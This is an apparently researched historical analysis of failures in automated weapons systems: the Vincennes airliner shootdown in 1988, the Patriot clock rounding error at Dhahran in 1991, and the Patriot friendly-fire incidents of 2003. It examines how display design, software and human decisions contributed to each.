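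A third explanation is that an operator looked up the wrong aircraft because the airliner's track number had changed. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. Sides was also tracking it, as 4131, and sharing its data by radio link. At 10:18, Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. By 10:21, a British ship on the link was using 4474 for an American attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Rogers later said that he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with Rogers, argues that an operator typed in the old number and read out the attack jet's descent.

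The tapes confirm that the track number changed and that the link reused the old one. They also show that someone at a Vincennes console selected track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when the jet was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but it was flying at about 380. The closeness of the remembered speeds to the jet's is the best evidence that the crew mixed up the two aircraft.

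But the only evidence for the crucial steps, the question and the answer, is Rogers's memory. A single five-second reading also cannot show a descent. Aegis dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds later, which on Fogarty's timeline was just before the coordinator began reporting a dive. Dotterway adds a statistical argument that the close relationship between altitude and range in the Aegis data no longer holds when she includes the reading for 4474. This proves that the reading came from a different aircraft, which nobody disputes, but not that anyone on Vincennes confused the two.

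Fogarty found no "track crossover", but he was checking whether two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which does not rule out someone using the airliner's old number. The evidence is too weak to treat that mix-up as established fact, as Cox does. The numbering system did have a real design fault, which could plausibly have contributed to the shootdown.

The explanations are compatible. Someone could have misread a confusing display or read the wrong track, and a frightened team that expected an attack could have spread the error.

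### Whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, approaching and silent. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information, he "might not have engaged".

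Crowe's view implies that a captain should fire even when he has considerable doubt. Suppose that failing to stop an attack would have killed 37 people, as on Stark, and that firing on an airliner by mistake would kill 290. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths only if the aircraft is at least 89 per cent likely to be hostile. If the attack would also have killed 290 people, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Rogers had no such numbers, and his orders put the defence of his ship first. But an accurate report of a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, inside a commercial air corridor, would have made it hard to justify even a 50 per cent estimate that the aircraft was hostile.

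### What testing had missed

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a report on weapons testing three weeks after the shootdown. It had finished its interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight did not influence the answers. According to Ding, the report found that RCA's Aegis test site in Moorestown, New Jersey, was on land, could not fire missiles and used a different version of Aegis from the one at sea. It also found that threats in the sea trials came only from a predictable area, and that crews could see other aircraft leaving the range just before a test attack, which helped them predict the attack's timing, direction and type.

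These findings show that the Navy did not know how well crews would use Aegis under pressure, but not that a more realistic missile attack would have exposed the problem on Vincennes, where the crew needed to recognise an airliner. The ship's own training had a similar gap. In May 1988, the crew practised against 17 attacking aircraft near the Philippines, with ordinary air traffic nearby. They told friend from foe mainly by Mode IV, an IFF signal that friendly military aircraft send. It could not have distinguished an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, since neither would send it. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated hostile targets.

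### In what sense the automation was premature

Aegis was not rushed. RCA won the main contract in 1969, and the first Aegis cruiser entered service in 1983. Jaffe had lost his argument about the display long before the shootdown, so more time alone would not have fixed the display. Fixing it required someone with authority to listen to him, or to have experienced crews try it while RCA could still change it cheaply.

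The Navy rushed Aegis into a new use. It ordered Vincennes to the Gulf on 20 April 1988, and the ship left five days later without completing two exercises that normally prepared crews for the region. Fogarty still judged its training adequate. According to Cox, this was the first time one of the newest Aegis cruisers had operated in such confined waters, and the Navy's top officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost, had objected to sending it. Fogarty said the Navy's weapons could "often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". The Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, where an approaching aircraft is less likely to be an airliner and a crew has longer to check.

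The Navy deployed Aegis to the Gulf prematurely, before crews understood how the system could mislead them in crowded airspace. But it had a serious reason to send Vincennes. Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the strait that could reach their targets within seconds of launch, and Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the best defence against them. The Navy could have kept Vincennes in the region to guard against missiles but away from gun battles under a civilian air route.

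Avoiding the chase would have required a more cautious captain than Rogers. Cox writes that other sailors called Vincennes a "robo-cruiser", partly because of its technology and partly because Rogers handled it aggressively. A superior had already ordered the ship back once that morning. If Rogers had not chased the boats, he could have given the airliner his full attention, and it would have looked much less like part of an attack. Changing the software would not have corrected his decision to pursue the boats.

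A fully automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared the airliner. The system measured position, speed and height well, but it did not identify aircraft types, and people supplied the F-14 label. An automatic weapon that acted on this label could have fired sooner, since Rogers held fire at 20 miles. The automation failed in how it passed information to people. It gathered accurate data faster than the crew could absorb it, did not display the altitude trend, changed a track number without alerting the crew, and let a stray signal appear to come from the wrong aircraft.

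### What the shootdown cost the United States

The United States lost no ship, aircraft or sailor to the mistake. Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown, and Crowe recommended keeping an Aegis cruiser in the region. The shootdown is therefore weak evidence that flawed automation puts the military using it at a disadvantage.

The financial cost was also small for a military power. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

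The damage to American credibility was greater. Officials first said that the airliner was descending and outside its air corridor, but Roberts notes that both claims were false. Crowe told reporters that Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. The department initially removed the ship's entry into Iranian waters from the public version of the inquiry. In 1992, journalists from *Newsweek* and ABC accused the Navy of a cover-up. Fogarty had recommended no punishment, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. According to Cox, Iranians still believe that the United States shot down the airliner deliberately.

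## The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The attack, Iraq's worst of the war, killed 28 soldiers and wounded 98. An American Patriot battery was guarding an air base two miles away. Like the gun on Stark, it never fired, but this time the crew had left the system on and ready. The system had been running for about 100 hours, and over that time a tiny rounding error had grown until the radar was searching for the missile in the wrong place.

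### An anti-aircraft weapon turned against missiles

Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO) report on the failure, they expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In the late 1980s the Army adapted Patriot to stop some short-range ballistic missiles. It first changed the software, then added a new interceptor, PAC-2, with a faster fuse and a warhead that threw heavier fragments.

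Iraq's Al-Hussein missile flew at about 2,000 to 2,200 metres a second, faster than the missiles the U.S. Army had prepared for. Iraqi engineers had doubled the range of the Soviet Scud by lengthening its fuel tanks and cutting its warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein, and the Army had three PAC-2 interceptors.

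According to *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's 1992 testimony to Congress for GAO, the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, identified and made the necessary software changes in less than a week. Factories sped up production so much that about 600 PAC-2 interceptors were in the Gulf by the end of January 1991. In about five months, the coalition had gone from no defence against the Al-Hussein to the first combat use of a ballistic missile defence.

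That helped the coalition even if Patriot hit very few missiles. Even Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became the system's best-known critic, granted in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) that it had a "tremendous positive psychological and political impact for the coalition".

The Army kept changing the software as it learned how Scuds flew. GAO counted six modifications during the conflict, and each required crews to shut the system down for at least an hour or two.

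### How a rounding error moved the search area

Patriot's radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that behaves like a Scud, the software predicts where the object will next appear. It then processes echoes only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the software confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

The software made the prediction by multiplying the missile's velocity by the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (it begins 0.000110011001100), much as one third never ends in decimal. The registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the number short and stored a value slightly below 0.1.

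Arnold (2000) calculates the clock error in *The Patriot Missile Failure*. The computer's stored value for a tenth of a second was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds, so the clock lost that much time at every count. In 100 hours it counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths of a second and lost 3.6 million × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate.

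| Hours of continuous running | Clock error, in seconds | Shift of the range gate, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, so the limit came at about 20 hours. If 55 metres was 20 per cent, the gate was about 275 metres deep, and after 100 hours it was off by two and a half times its own depth. (Arnold's figures give a shift of about 570 metres, because he uses a slower speed for the Scud. The table implies about 2,000 metres a second, which is closer to the Al-Hussein's real speed.)

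A slightly slow clock should not by itself have spoiled the tracking. The prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, and if both times are wrong by almost the same amount, the errors cancel when the software subtracts one from the other. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained that they did not cancel because of a wartime modification. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places the program needed it. The software therefore sometimes subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way.

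Suppose the radar detects a Scud after exactly 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, and again a tenth of a second later. With the old conversion, the two times are 359,999.6567 and 359,999.7567 seconds, and their difference is correct to about one part in a million. If the software converts only the later time accurately, it subtracts 359,999.6567 from 360,000.1 and gets 0.4433 seconds. It then expects a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second to have moved 887 metres, when it has moved 200.

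Skeel does not name his source for the incomplete change, and GAO does not mention the change in its report, although its staff examined the code. But Skeel's account explains why the errors failed to cancel, which GAO's does not. If he is right, Patriot had a harmless rounding error for years until a hurried improvement made it dangerous.

### Two weeks to deliver a repair

American commanders had portable data recorders that could have shown how Patriot was performing, but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, and showed the range gate drifting.

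Officials there thought that Israel's eight-hour runs were unusual. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, five days after receiving the data. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming, but they did not specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target.

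The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents, reports that the tape carrying the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be right if the tape then took two days to reach the battery.

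The crew could have restored the radar's accuracy without the tape by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The project office had enough information to tell crews when to do this, since a 20 per cent shift in eight hours means a 50 per cent shift in 20 hours. GAO found that officials never used the Israeli data to work this out. The battery's 100 hours must have begun on about 21 February, the day of the vague message. By GAO's figures, it had been unable to track a Scud for roughly the last 80 of them.

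Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, watched the attack on a monitor in an underground bunker. According to The Seattle Times, he saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and noticed that the battery's radar was not tracking it. Army investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know the exact cause.

Ding, in *Machine Failing*, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. This fits the evidence, since the technicians did not know how long crews were running the system. But he also argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. That goes too far, because Army commanders declined the recorders and an Army office sent a warning that did not say how many hours of running were too long. An instruction to restart the system every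 eight hours would probably have been enough to prevent the failure.

More caution before fielding would have taken little time. A crew could have found the fault by running a battery for a day and then feeding it a simulated Scud. The Army ran an endurance test after the war, and it could have done so earlier without withholding Patriot from the Gulf. Even if the fault arrived with a late update, a day's test would have added little to the ten days the repair spent in transit.

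Dhahran also partly supports the case for speed. Users in combat exposed a fault that the designers had missed, and programmers corrected it within days. Faster delivery would have put the correction in place before the attack. But if Skeel's account is correct, an earlier rapid update had created the problem, so sending out untested updates faster could also have spread new faults faster.

### How many Scuds Patriot stopped

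The clock error caused the 28 deaths only if a Patriot with an accurate clock would have stopped that Scud. People have argued ever since about how likely that was.

During the war, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*. The Army later gave lower overall success rates, which *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) lists as 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992. The last figure covers the roughly 44 Scuds at which crews fired at least one Patriot. The Army counted 22 warheads destroyed or disabled, four diverted or weakened, and 18 failures.

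The Army had poor evidence for these figures. A Patriot console showed a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded roughly when and where the computer expected. The system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy the target. Davis found that operators sometimes reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The main study of damage on the ground covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It relied on one engineer, who often reached the craters after they had been filled in, and it counted a warhead as destroyed unless there was evidence of damage.

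By April 1992 the Army was highly confident of warhead kills in only about 25 per cent of its Scud engagements. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed those cases. It found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, for about 9 per cent of engagements, and weaker evidence for the other 16 per cent. GAO concluded that the data could not establish how well Patriot had performed, so the true success rate could be higher than 9 per cent. Hildreth's *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), written for the Congressional Research Service, applied a stricter standard and found sufficiently credible data for only one warhead kill.

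Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, looked for evidence of failure in television footage of 33 attempts to intercept 18 Scuds. An exploding Patriot leaves a fireball that stays almost still, which gives a fixed point for measuring the Scud's position. The video has 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames, so its position when the Patriot explodes is uncertain by about that much. In one attempt over Riyadh, the gap between the fireball and the Scud was nine times the distance the Scud moved per frame, or about 630 metres if both distances lay at the same angle to the camera. A Patriot has to explode within about 10 metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. Lewis and Postol found many such misses and no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

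The video evidence had serious critics. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that several experts thought news footage was too slow, lacked depth and could not show miss distances from a single camera. GAO did not conduct its own technical review of the videos. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had cooperated with Raytheon, argued that slow video would always show the Patriot exploding behind the Scud, making even a hit look like a miss. His argument could explain a gap equal to the movement in one frame, but not in nine frames. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* gives Postol's median miss distance as 600 metres.

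Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on a panel of the American Physical Society, examined the objections in detail and rejected most of them. They compared the two sets of results, without making their own measurements of the videos, and found that Lewis and Postol had identified 19 failures with extensive ground damage or a visible flash on impact. Even if every other Patriot engagement had succeeded, that was one more failure than the Army admitted for the whole war.

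Videos can show a wide miss much more reliably than a kill, and Lewis and Postol lacked footage for about a third of the engagements. The footage was also much stronger evidence against a high success rate than against a moderate one, according to Postol's calculation for Congress. He had seen about 25 misses and one possible hit in Saudi Arabia. If Patriot had stopped 80 per cent of Scuds with three shots at each, he put the odds against such a sample at more than 60,000 to 1. At a 40 per cent success rate, the odds were only about 17 to 1. He assumed that the footage was a random sample and that each shot was independent, but two Patriots fired at the same Scud may well miss for the same reason.

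Charles Zraket, a defence engineer, defended Patriot by pointing to the lack of catastrophic damage in cities where more than 30 Scuds had fallen. But some of those Scuds could have failed on their own. The lengthened Scud often broke up on re-entry, so its warhead flew ahead of debris that could attract the interceptors. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found that crews had launched at least 45 per cent of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. Israel had investigated the impacts more thoroughly than the Army had in Saudi Arabia, and its wartime defence minister and chief of staff later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country.

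The Army's highest claims for Patriot's interception rate are not credible, and the true rate was probably low, though nobody can give an exact figure. The rate affects the estimate of how many deaths the clock error caused. If Patriot stopped 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia, as the Army claimed in 1992, a working battery would have saved about 20 of the 28 soldiers on average. At 9 per cent, it would have saved two or three. The House committee warned that commanders who believed the inflated figures could endanger soldiers in later wars, and the Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode more after 1991.

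## How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003

The US Army spent about $3 billion improving Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. By the time coalition forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot batteries had a better radar, and some had a new interceptor, PAC-3, which rams its target instead of exploding nearby. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). Yet within two weeks Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

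John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly jets. The Defense Science Board lists nine missile engagements and three friendly-fire incidents, but no Patriot fired in the third incident, the attack on the radar. The correct figures are therefore 11 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents, not the 12 engagements that some readers get by adding the Board's numbers. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) uses the same breakdown. The 11 engagements exclude Iraqi missiles that crews chose to ignore. Central Command, the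 American headquarters for the war, had counted six of these by late April, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

### The RAF Tornado

The first jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710, flown by Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. It puts the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both published dates are correct.

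The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The crew had checked that their IFF switches were set correctly, and the pilot had just begun his descent. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and launched. The interceptor hit the jet at about 18,000 feet and killed both men instantly.

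Patriot's software had applied the label because the jet's flight path, as it descended towards its runway, matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The software also counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so when the crew got no reply to their own signal, that was not independent evidence that the target was hostile.

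The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004), drawing on Central Command's findings, reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired on the jet from 25 kilometres away. They had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot false alarms.

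The board also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed. But the label itself made waiting look dangerous. At 250 metres a second, a jet takes 100 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, while a missile flying at 700 metres a second takes 36. A crew that believed the symbol had good reason not to spend the time that would have exposed the mistake. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the false label and the jet's destruction, without giving a source. The board had witness statements from both countries, so its figure of a minute for the decision deserves more weight.)

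### What "autonomous" meant

The British board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer chose to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

Some press reports confused the two meanings. FlightGlobal wrote that "autonomous mode" caused the false classification, but the cause was the broad criteria in the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers an Army briefing that contained the sentence "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", and presents that sentence as advice against automatic mode. If the Army was using the word as the British board did, it was advising against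 leaving batteries isolated.

A person apparently decided to fire, since the board's summary describes the crew launching the missile after having a minute to decide. The summary does not mention whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode.

Isolation deprived the crew of evidence that could have contradicted the label. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew with the battalion's full picture could have seen two aircraft on a normal approach, one of them clearly friendly. The board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew identify ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

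### Why the Tornado did not answer

Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF, an encrypted signal called Mode 4 and a simpler one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of the missing communications. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them may not have made a difference. The board thought the Tornado's IFF most likely failed to respond because of a power failure, which could have disabled Mode 1 too.

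Ground crew had tested the jet's Mode 4 before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen could have used it only if they knew theirs had failed.

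Early reports blamed the jet's two dead crewmen. Riggs (2004) writes in *Blue On Blue* that other Patriot crews heard that the men were at fault, and later news accounts said they had failed to turn on their IFF. Government Executive reported that the jet had missed its safe corridor into Kuwait. But the board concluded that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, deliberately or by accident, and that the jet had followed the published procedures for speed and height. Whoever wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

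### How the British and American findings differ

Central Command published its conclusions on 14 May 2004, the same day as the British. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules and without negligence.

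The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It named eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the missile criteria, the rules, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

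The two findings are compatible, since the board also believed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But the American explanation is incomplete, because a missing reply should only have left the Tornado unidentified. The software instead labelled it as an incoming missile, using criteria that people had chosen, and the crew relied on that label when they fired. Other people had sent the battery to war ahead of its communications equipment.

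### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

The next incident took place on Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* shows that Central Command announced it the next day, which explains why FlightGlobal dates it to 25 March.

An American F-16 pilot saw a cockpit warning that a ground radar was tracking him. He fired an AGM-88, an anti-radiation missile of the general kind that the Patriot crew in Kuwait thought they were facing. It damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

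The Defense Science Board found that the pilot believed he was attacking an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing office, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but not that it was a Patriot. His belief was reasonable because an enemy battery could have been tracking him over Iraqi territory. He had no way to use IFF to check whether the battery was friendly.

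He could have called an AWACS radar plane to get the battery to stop, but that would have been slower. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who describes other aircrews doing this when Patriot radars tracked them, as well as dropping chaff and manoeuvring hard. A pilot who expected a missile within seconds might not have risked waiting for an answer. Coyle thought the pilot "did the right thing".

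It is much less clear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for a launch. Government Executive adds that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the jet as an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, agrees about the absent crew and automatic mode but says the software correctly identified the jet as friendly from its IFF.

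The battery did not fire, which fits StrategyPage's account, but the F-16's missile may have arrived before the battery could launch. The Army's public statement covers the incident in one sentence, and neither it nor the Defense Science Board's unclassified summary gives the battery's mode or how it labeled the jet. The incident is therefore weak evidence that automatic mode nearly killed a pilot. The radar tracked a friendly aircraft, and the pilot destroyed his own side's equipment after a warning that did not identify whose radar it was.

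### The Navy F/A-18 and the launchers in standby

Lieutenant Nathan White died ten days after the Tornado's crew. He was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Investigates Fighter Jet Crash* (2003) puts the loss at 3:45 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 April, or 11:45 p.m. in Iraq. A user-edited record, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, puts it at 00:45 on 3 April. The one-hour difference matches Iraq's switch to summer time on 1 April. Central Command's investigators used 2 April.

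By then commanders had tried to prevent another accident like the Tornado shootdown. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had batteries switch their launchers to standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. They kept automatic mode because a ballistic missile leaves people too little time to engage it manually.

(Hawley's earlier article, Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), dates the use of standby to after both shootdowns. His later version is more credible, because Riggs, writing within a year of the events, also describes an order to bring the launchers up just before White's death.)

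The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what happened next. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided that it was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

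Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, says the battery that appeared to be under attack was Echo. His sources told him Echo's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position. Intelligence officers had warned the battalion to expect chemical attacks in that area.

The tactical director, the officer running the battle at the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the software could engage a track it had labelled as a ballistic missile without further permission. Only the lack of an available launcher was preventing a launch, and once one was ready, the system fired. According to Riggs, two interceptors launched before anyone at Echo could open the display that showed the target's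 speed.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and left an operator to authorise the shot. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Standby let people block every launch, but in automatic mode they could not ready the launchers without also firing. The Army later added Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers available but requires an operator to consent to each engagement.

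### A second jet that another crew spared

Echo's crew celebrated when their screens showed that the target had been destroyed. Riggs reports that about 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was watching the other F/A-18 in White's pair when its symbol changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived.

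Alpha was further from the front and had more time. But the next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. Although Echo had authority to fire in that situation, its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. These two decisions suggest that crews could reject a false label when they had either time or a recent reason to doubt the system.

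Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown, so he relies on unnamed soldiers for all of this. Better evidence may not exist, because he found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. The Army therefore lacked recordings, as it had in 1991.

### Three accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown

Central Command released only a summary, 20 months after White's death. The table compares that summary, as reported by The Washington Post and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, with what Hawley and Riggs learned.

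| Question | Central Command | Hawley | Riggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen? | White's jet, mistaken for a missile | A false track caused by radar interference, with no missile behind it | White's jet, shown with a missile symbol |
| What did the command post order? | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready, as preparation | Launchers up, which led to an automatic launch |
| What did the soldiers do wrong? | They broke standard launch procedures, with no details given | They did what the Army had trained them to do | They had no time to check the target's speed |

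Hawley and Riggs are more convincing about the order than Central Command is. They describe the same mechanism, and Hawley had read documents from the official inquiries and spoken to investigators. Central Command's version describes the order's effect but obscures the possibility that the officer who gave it did not intend to fire.

The first row is harder to settle. In 2007 and 2011, Hawley also described the jet as misclassified. In 2017 he wrote that the interceptors had flown towards a missile that did not exist. A PAC-3 switches on its own radar as it nears its target, and he thinks this radar searched for the missile and found White's jet instead. Postol, who had criticized Patriot's 1991 record, offered a similar explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suspected that nearby Patriot radars were picking up one another's signals and generating false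 targets, and he noted that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets.

Whether the radar was following White's jet or a false track caused by interference affects which safeguard could have saved him. If it was following his jet, anyone who checked the track's speed would probably have seen that it was an aircraft, but a false track might have shown the speed of a real missile. Interference could also have produced both batteries' reports, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence of a real missile. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook the jet for a missile, and without recordings neither explanation can be ruled out.

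The investigators also disagreed about blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not destroyed the interceptors in flight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. General John Abizaid, its commander, had asked for a review of the findings, but his spokeswoman did not know the result.

Hawley thought the board had judged the director with hindsight, because the crews believed they were shooting at a real missile. Central Command's decision was fairer. The director could have stopped the launch by checking which mode the batteries were in, but commanders had created the danger by combining automatic mode with launchers in standby.

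## Why the Patriot errors were foreseeable, and what they cost

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley, who worked on Patriot's development from the late 1970s, that the designers had adapted the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, and the Army deployed it briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was sensible for a weapon meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space". No friendly jets fly that high, and a wasted interceptor would matter little in a nuclear war.

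Patriot fights much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly jets and airliners, so it has far more chances to mistake one object for another. Crews could switch its automatic mode on or off, but they had few opportunities to influence an engagement while it was running.

### From early caution to routine use

While Patriot was in development, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be its normal operating mode. Hawley's studies suggested that the mode's logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the first units received Patriot in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. The designers had included it because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some extreme Cold War battle.

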